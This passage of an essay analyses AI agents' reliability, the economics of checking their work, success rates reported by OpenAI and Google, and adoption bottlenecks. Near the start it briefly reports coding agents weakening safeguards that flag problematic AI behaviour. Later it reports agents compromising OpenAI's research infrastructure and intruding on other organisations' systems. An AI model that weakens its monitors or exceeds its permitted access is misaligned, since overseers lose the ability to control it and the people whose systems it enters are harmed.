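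Where checking works, it is an easy way to make an agent more reliable. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a check catches nine in ten of its mistakes so that the agent can correct them, 99.9% of its steps end up right. The chance of finishing a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 90% without any improvement in the model. Another check that caught nine in ten of the remaining mistakes would raise it to 99%.

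A second check often adds less than that, because it tends to miss the same mistakes. If an agent misreads a request and then writes its own tests, the tests will contain the same misreading. If one mistake in ten is of this kind, no number of such tests will get the agent beyond 99.9%, so somebody has to compare the result with what the customer wanted.

Agents can also damage the checks on them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

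Mistakes in mathematics can compound but do little lasting harm. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how OpenAI published a set of results from an internal model on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. There is time to find an error in a manuscript, and withdrawing the manuscript undoes most of the damage.

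### What a mistake costs

How many nines of reliability an agent needs depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an agent does it for $5, but nobody notices when the agent fails, and each failure costs $1,000. The agent then costs an average of $5 plus $1,000 times its failure rate, which is less than $100 only if it fails less than 9.5% of the time. It therefore needs about one nine.

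Suppose somebody spends $20 checking each result, catches every failure and pays a person $100 to redo each failed task. If the agent fails 20% of the time, the average cost per task is $45, made up of $5 for the agent, $20 for the check and $20 for the repeated work. Using the agent is cheaper than paying a person to do every task as long as it fails less than 75% of the time.

A real check will miss some failures, so the table assumes it misses one in ten. The table shows the highest failure rate at which the agent still saves money.

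| Cost of a failure that nobody catches | No check | $20 check that catches nine failures in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 0.95% | 6.9% |
| $100,000 | 0.095% | 0.74% |

When an uncaught failure costs $100,000, checking an agent's work lowers the reliability it needs from 99.9% to 99%. Even with the check, the agent still has to improve one nine at a time, as in Karpathy's "march of nines." A robotaxi failure can kill someone, and there is usually no time for a check.

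If a perfect check cost $80 instead of $20, because the reviewer had to redo most of the work, the agent would have to fail less than 15% of the time to be cheaper than a person. The agent can fail more often if people make mistakes too. If people fail 2% of the time, at $1,000 per failure, the cost of using a person rises to $120, and an unchecked agent is cheaper if it fails less than 11.5% of the time.

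### How often agents succeed at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how agents do on work tasks from the companies' own staff, rather than on tasks designed as tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

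OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up from November 2026, looked at how often agents succeed without intervention. EconoTimes gives the estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. By that measure, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. It would have nearly quadrupled if it had followed METR's trend.

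OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. As people learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI would still benefit, but the models' progress would be less impressive. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the figures excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those tasks are probably the hardest to check, so the success rate across all tasks may be lower.

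Agents' success varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrote that agents failed at this coding work 75% of the time. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes tasks on which agents succeeded with help.

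OpenAI's researchers still find agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the figure is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

People can want an agent that usually fails on its own, as the cost example shows. With a perfect $20 check, an agent that fails 54% of the time, as OpenAI's did on two-to-four-hour tasks, costs $79 per task, against $100 for a person. At the 75% failure rate for code that runs models, the agent breaks even. This assumes a person has to redo each failed task from scratch, which is often too pessimistic.

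Google has published less detail and drawn more cautious conclusions. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and found that agents were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person mostly rewrote, so it is not the rate at which agents failed.

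### Why benchmarks look so much better

Naam used these two companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. At 80% success, he found, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. A reconstruction of the best benchmark performance on 1 September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine.

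Naam's explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and much real work, even in computer science, is messier. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no real-world data when they built their models.

He prints three objections from critics. One is that Epoch AI's index of general ability, which he used to estimate the benchmark horizons, may be the wrong measure. This is a fair point, since he got his 26.7 hours by converting one kind of score into another, but only a very bad conversion would account for a factor of 33.

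Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that OpenAI's and Google's data are a poor guide to the best agents. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's data with benchmark estimates for its own models. The ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, are about four times as large. A lead by Anthropic could explain that factor of four, but not the ratios of 33 and 41. Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

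The objection about impossible tasks is probably the strongest. Benchmark designers try to include only tasks that somebody can finish, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system, or to pursue an idea that could never work. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not get above 80%. If one in ten were, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. A modest share of impossible tasks can therefore greatly shorten an 80% horizon while hardly affecting a 50% one.

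OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Agents at OpenAI succeeded unaided on slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours. That is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, a large gap but much smaller than 33-fold. If so, their 80% horizon was a tenth or less of their 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6 in METR's tests. So agents fall short of very high reliability in real work as well as in benchmarks.

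Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, progress is four or five months behind the scenario eighteen months after its publication. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that delay makes them about 2.4 times shorter than predicted. Nearly all of the 111-fold gap in Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* must therefore come from the difference between benchmark tasks and a company's daily work, rather than from slow progress on the benchmarks.

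### Where the parallel with cars holds

Agents are most like self-driving cars in work where a mistake does harm before anyone can catch it, most clearly in physical systems. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems must fail no more than about once in 100 million hours of operation, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it would fail about 2.6 million times as often. Closing that gap would take more than six tenfold reductions in the failure rate, or over six years even at one reduction a year.

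The comparison is crude, because an hour of a person's work on a METR task is not equivalent to an hour of running a power grid. The standard is also stricter than the one society applies to drivers. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers in the mid-2010s caused a death about once in four million hours. Engineers can also put conventional safety equipment around an AI component to keep its mistakes from reaching the machinery, but somebody has to design that check for each system.

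Payments and medicine fall in between. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone within minutes, but a bank can hold a large payment until a second person approves it. A pharmacist can question a prescription before the patient takes the first pill, but nobody can recall a drug that a pump has delivered. In such work, an agent can prepare actions long before it is reliable enough to carry them out alone. The remaining errors will mostly delay the removal of the last human approval, and with it much of the saving in wages.

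Another group of tasks does no sudden harm but is hard to check. A strategy, a legal opinion or a research plan may look good for months before anyone finds out that it was wrong, and reviewing it properly can take as long as writing it. These are the tasks with $80 checks in the cost example. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. Nobody can count the last few errors in such work, which is a bigger problem than how long they take to remove. As a result, neither the developer nor the customer knows how many nines of reliability an agent has.

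Most programming tolerates errors better than driving does, which is why agents could become useful there at much lower reliability. But some of their mistakes are as hard to tolerate as a car's. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls. California's Department of Motor Vehicles similarly barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Both responded to one kind of failure, regardless of how good the average record was.

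## Will customers, costs and institutions hold agents back?

Even if agents made no serious mistakes, companies with existing staff, software and habits would still have to adopt them. Rodney Brooks thinks this takes much longer than most AI forecasts allow. In his August 2026 essay on time scales, he separates four processes that people tend to confuse.

Research on a new idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype grows fastest. Brooks reports that no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents in mid-2025, and that about a year later nearly every AI advertisement he found on a bus was for them. He thinks deployment at scale, the step from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes 20 years or more for software. Even though an extra copy costs nothing to make, adoption is slow because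 some firms wait to see how others get on and some do not want to change how they work. Reshaping the economy takes longest, and electricity in homes, commercial aviation and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of deployment at scale to do it.

A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology on his list. His warning is fair, but it does not settle whether the cycles have shortened.

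### Does software take 20 years to spread?

Brooks's main example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft dominated the market. Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Linux now runs most servers and billions of phones.

The example depends on which start and end dates are used. Microsoft was Linux's main competitor, so it was about the last company likely to adopt it. Google was running its search engine on Linux in the late 1990s. Phones with Android, which Google built on Linux, went on sale in 2008. Counting from then, since Brooks's definition requires a well-engineered product, Android took about six years to reach a billion users, but nobody had to reorganise a business to use an Android phone.

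Chatbots spread even faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* cites a Pew Research finding that 60% of American adults were using models like ChatGPT in 2026. Twenty years is clearly too long for software that a person can use by opening a browser. Agents take more effort to use, since the user has to connect accounts, grant permissions and supervise the results.

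Businesses have been slower. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and just under 10% did in August 2025. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches half of firms in late 2029 and 90% in 2033, eleven years after ChatGPT's release. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the survey counts a firm even if it uses AI for one small thing. Still, the curve suggests that ten years is a better guess than twenty for when most firms will use some AI, with heavy use of agents coming later.

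### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and then organisations, laws and norms change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and better models do not remove the limits on the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the cost of the delay is obvious.

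This makes their thesis hard to test by watching AI improve. When they restated it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, they wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. The relevant evidence is how much people use AI and what for. In his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compared the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI raises output in those hours by 25%, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

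Their newsletter gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning models. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But some barriers can fall quickly. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so that people didn't have to change their habits.

They also objected to a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because growth slowed once curious people had tried it and the total had only doubled a year later. They were right that two months of growth proved little, but the slowdown didn't last, and the number of users has since grown sixfold.

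Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted much of the progress in AI without giving up the thesis. In May 2026 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct unless it is broken by something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, and announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks.

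### How factories gained from electricity

Narayanan's main historical analogy is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied. Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites David's figures for 1900, two decades after the light bulb, when only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

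By 1919 electricity supplied just over half of factory power, but factories had gained little from it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe about three decades in which manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, which is at most 35% in total. In the following decade it grew by about 76%, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

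The reason lies in how factories used the motors. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected them to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which changed little. In the 1920s they increasingly gave each machine its own motor, so they could arrange machines in the order the work required, in light single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

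Owners had waited partly because their old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. When mass immigration ended, hourly wages relative to prices rose to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to use each worker well. David and Wright attribute the surge to both electricity and the change in the labour market, so reorganisation is not the whole explanation.

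Most companies now use agents roughly as factory owners first used electric motors. Suppose an insurance claim needs two hours of work but takes ten days, because it spends most of that time waiting for approval. An agent that does the work in ten minutes saves nearly two hours of wages, but the customer still waits almost ten days. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to change who approves what.

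Survey evidence partly fits this. Blake (2026), in *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds*, cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of individuals reported productivity gains, but only 6% of companies were high performers. McKinsey associates high performance with redesigning work, though well-run companies may simply be better at both. Gartner (2026), a technology advisory firm, surveyed managers of computer infrastructure, and those who had succeeded with AI mainly credited fitting it into existing workflows and having executives' support. The two findings may both be right if fitting AI into existing workflows brings the first gains and redesigning them brings the large ones.

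A company can reorganise around agents without waiting for a building to wear out, but it has to change contracts, jobs and regulations, some of which last longer than buildings.

### Do customers want agents?

Virtual reality stalled because few people wanted it, but businesses clearly want agents. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. That total includes chatbots as well as agents. Growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter, but at that rate revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of about three cents, while Meta's headset division lost about ten dollars.

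It is less clear that customers are getting their money's worth. In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) adds Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. The others had relabelled chatbots and similar products, so some of the cancelled projects will never have involved an agent. Gartner was still making this forecast in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

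A 40% cancellation rate would be fairly good compared with expert systems, most of which were out of use about five years after Gill's catalogue listed them. Companies also ought to cancel some cheap experiments. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, but this counts firms rather than projects. If each project had a 5% chance of ending that way, 64% of firms with 20 projects would have abandoned at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

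Just 3% of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings, according to a Gartner report (Moore, 2026). The low figure partly depends on how ambitious the goals were, and Blake reports that 85% of organisations still plan to spend more on AI in 2027. In Gartner's infrastructure survey, from late 2025, 28% of AI uses fully succeeded, 20% failed outright, and the rest fell in between. The managers in that survey were judging products older than the coding agents that impressed Karpathy that December. But the 3% figure dates from October 2026, so better models have not yet solved the problem for most companies.

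### Cheap alternatives and jobs

Agents compete with people, whose wages are low in some trades. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, where wages are highest. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) reported that the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Answering customers' questions was one of the first jobs people expected language models to take over, so a fall of about 5% in nearly three years is modest.

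Demand for skilled workers can also hold up when AI takes over part of their work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. He has since withdrawn that forecast. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans.

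Layoffs are a poor measure of how much work agents do. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs in an ordinary month. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at large companies and found that about 80% of those trying out or using autonomous technology had cut staff. But the cuts were nearly as common where the technology had brought small or negative returns as where it had paid off, so many of these companies were probably cutting staff for other reasons or in the hope of future savings.

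### Connections, upkeep and computing power

An agent needs access to the customer's records and to software that other people control. In 2025 half of the marketing technology managers surveyed by Gartner (2025) said their organisations lacked the technical and data systems that agents require. Of those using or testing vendors' agents, 45% said the agents fell short of what the vendors had promised. The owners of outside software can also refuse access. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users.

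Upkeep was already a problem for XCON, whose specialists had to change about half its rules every year. Agents need less upkeep because they can read a revised manual without anyone rewriting their rules. But someone still has to keep the manual correct, update permissions and test the agent again whenever its model changes. Many vendors send their own engineers to set agents up. Компьютерное Обозрение reports a Gartner forecast that 70% of companies will abandon agents built this way by 2028, because costs rise quickly and the companies cannot develop the systems themselves once the engineers leave. Gill found the same pattern in the expert systems of the 1980s. Unlike those systems, though, coding agents can do part of their own maintenance.

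Customers do not need to buy a new device to use agents, but developers need enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its loss. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is relying on continued growth. If growth stops, customers may face higher prices or a supplier in financial trouble. By contrast, electricity became cheaper for the factories David and Wright studied just before they reorganised.

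### Liability, permission and human backup

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI tells customers. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives companies a reason to check agents carefully, but it also clarifies their liability. Insurance is less settled. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

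Permission for ordinary office work is easy to get because tasks such as writing a spreadsheet require no licence. Doctors, by contrast, face malpractice claims, professional codes and rules on medical devices. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

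Governments can also restrict the models themselves. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued against limits on which models companies may release. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic resumed selling them on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

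Longer delays are possible, because the public is uneasy. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results vary widely because each pollster worded the question differently. The analysis followed several incidents in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, but California's treatment of Cruise and Waymo suggests that a serious accident can change a regulator's mind in days.

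Most companies still want a person in charge of each agent. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025 and found that 75% were trying out or using some form of agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. Robotaxis also rely on human backup, but an agent's backup is usually the employee whose work it was meant to do. One remote Waymo worker can look after dozens of cars because the cars seldom need help, while an employee who has to read everything an agent produces can supervise only a few agents.

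### What agents have that the four technologies lacked

Agents start with several advantages. They run on computers that customers already own, whereas virtual reality needed a headset and robotaxis needed cars. Businesses already pay for them, and they are useful even if they fail often, as long as the failures are easy to find. Their developers are their first and most demanding users, so a programmer at Anthropic who finds a fault in a coding agent can help fix it the same day.

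Expert systems had milder versions of most of these advantages, but XCON stayed confined to one kind of job, so the advantages alone do not guarantee wide use.

Agents can also help build their successors. XCON, which configured Digital's computers, could not write its own next version. If agents speed up AI research, their weaknesses may disappear faster than those of any earlier technology.

### How much do agents speed up their own development?

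The companies that make agents disagree about whether agents are speeding up AI development. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August suggests a real speed-up, but Google's October safety report found no significant one. Decrypt reports that Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

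Google's position seems to have changed since. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) covers an interview in which Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing models newer than those in the October report. The incentives also differed, since a safety report that found a large acceleration could have led to extra precautions, while an executive gains by sounding ahead of competitors.

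If AI takes over a share *s* of research work, needs no human time for it and leaves the rest unchanged, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Anthropic's 26% gives 1.35 times, compared with the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate. The figures agree if AI also makes the work that people lead about a quarter faster, which seems reasonable. For research to go ten times as fast through takeover alone, AI would have to take over 90% of the work.

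The calculation assumes that human time is the limit on research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could both reduce the speed-up. A researcher with ten times as many ideas for experiments may not have the computers to run them, which would explain how Google could automate much of its coding and see little acceleration.

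Responding to Anthropic's chart, Narayanan distinguished five things that people often confuse: delegating tasks, automating them, automating the whole process, progressing faster, and recursive self-improvement. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, he says, but still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the tasks between tasks, such as deciding what to ask for, because these are hard to specify. Anthropic's chart showed 0% at the highest level of automation, so it does not contradict him. But the share for Claude-led work had also been almost zero only six months earlier.

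Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the AI, although they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. They are probably right about some of these bottlenecks and wrong about others. The table sets out these judgements.

| Cause of delay | Agents in late 2026 | Could better agents remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
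| Weak demand | Absent among businesses; unclear among households | Probably, if they need less supervision |
| Cheap and good substitutes | Depends on the trade | Partly, by costing less than the cheapest workers |
| Dependence on other systems | Present | Partly; they can write the connections but cannot grant themselves access |
| Upkeep | Present | Largely |
| Hardware | No device needed; computing power is expensive | Partly, through cheaper models |
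| Liability and permission | Depends on the trade; strong in medicine, weak in most office work | Only slowly, as courts and regulators see a good record |
| Human backup | Present almost everywhere | Yes, where somebody can check results cheaply |

Almost every cause of delay is weakest in programming, where workers are expensive, code is easy to test and nobody needs a licence. In call centres, agents face little legal resistance but compete with low-wage workers abroad. In medicine, adoption of a better model would still have to wait for hospitals, insurers and regulators, and radiologists may well keep their jobs for years after a model can read all of their scans.

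## Is it fair to judge agents by technologies chosen for being late?

This comparison includes expert systems, speech interfaces, virtual reality and self-driving cars because they were late. They can help explain why promised technologies arrive late, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Choosing only late technologies also weakens the explanations for their delay. Rare cases held back three of the four, which suggests that rare cases cause delay. But if technologies that arrived on time met just as many, something else must have caused the delay, and we couldn't find that out by studying only the four late ones.

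Answering the objection takes sets of forecasts that nobody picked for being wrong, and some cases in which forecasters were too cautious.

### What kind of thing is an agent?

Even with a complete list of past technologies, a forecaster would have to decide which of them resemble agents. The philosopher Alan Hájek described the general problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). People can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers had usually treated this as a flaw in the theory that defines probability as frequency within a class of cases. Hájek argued that rival theories have versions of the same problem, including the theory that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. A forecaster who calls 30% "just my opinion" still has to choose which past cases to base it on.

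AI agents are a heavily promoted invention, a kind of software, a way of automating skilled work and a business with billions of dollars in revenue. We would expect them to disappoint if we compared them with other heavily promoted inventions, but we would probably expect something better if we compared them with other businesses that have billions in revenue.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a related complaint in 2021, four years before he published *AI 2027*. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he listed eight things that people called the outside view. Only one was Kahneman's method of counting how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Others were extending a trend, deferring to a large group of experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a bias you suspect in yourself, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He put Ajeya Cotra's model of AI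 progress on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view.

Kokotajlo worried that people trust the other methods because Kahneman's has a good record. He wanted to keep all of them but call each by its own name. In his terms, comparing agents with four late technologies is an analogy, which is like a reference class except that the sample can be small and the similarities weak. Somebody who doubles every forecast for agents because cars took twice as long as promised is adjusting for bias, using a factor from a single case. In Kokotajlo's own example of this kind of adjustment, the speaker also doubles a forecast and admits to needing data.

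### How often forecasts come true

Several researchers have checked whole sets of forecasts, both hits and misses. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000.

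*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on 300 forecasts. Mullins, who had worked on that study, then checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, 128 of them about technology, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. The newest set comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's.

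| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Various | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Judges' average verdict was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Up to 10 | Happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% |
| | | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
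| Mullins, technology only | 128 | 10 or more | The same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |
| State of AI Report | 69 | 1 | The authors' own verdict | 48% |

"Close to the forecast date" means within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast counts as correct if the event came seven to thirteen years after the forecast was made.

Apart from the military set, most of these forecasts missed, so the four late technologies are less unusual than the objection suggests. But the success rates vary widely. Fye and colleagues found a rate of 14% for long-range forecasts, and Mullins found 37% using the same rule. The two studies used different documents, and the funder of Mullins's study had chosen its documents partly for their analytical rigour.

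Kott and Perconti's 76% probably reflects an easier test. They took forecasts from five sources, including a thriller by an American intelligence officer, and counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had proved a system in tests, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They ignored how many people used it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy.

The late technologies would have done well on that test. Suppose somebody had predicted in 1995 that by 2020 a program would take dictation at a natural pace, a headset would work without a computer for under $300, and driverless taxis would carry the public. All three predictions would have come true, the last in 2020. But people had promised mass use, and all three technologies fell short of that.

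Wise similarly found that, in much older forecasts, predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A forecast that agents will complete longer tasks is about the technology, while a forecast that they will replace workers is about its effects. Wise also found that experts predicted little better than anybody else.

Some results favour agents. Albright's judges approved about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications, but fewer than half of the others. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributed the difference he found to computing's steady trends in cost and ability, which forecasters could already extend in 1967. Agents have such a trend in METR's time horizon. Mullins found that forecasts extending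 a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were also better than average, but their data did not explain why. Self-driving cars have repeatedly missed their forecast dates, so that result looks like luck.

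Fye and colleagues and Mullins both concluded that forecasters are as likely to name a date too late as too early. This isn't good evidence against a general bias toward optimism, because only events that have happened have a date to compare with the forecast. In Mullins's timing analysis, 236 of 423 forecast events had happened. If half of those came later than forecast, and the 187 that had not happened also count as late, then about 72% of the forecasts were too early. The figure is rough because some of the 187 were forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, which can be wrong without being late.

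### Why these rates are hard to use

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for a grant-making foundation, was disappointed by what he could learn from it and the other studies. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives several of his reasons. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which is about as hard to check as "the year of agents". Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and anyone can score well by predicting only easy things.

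Mullins tried to account for easy predictions by comparing the forecasts with random guesses, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, assuming the event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. With a 40-year span, the guesses would have succeeded roughly 31% of the time, not far below technology forecasters' 37%. Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing.

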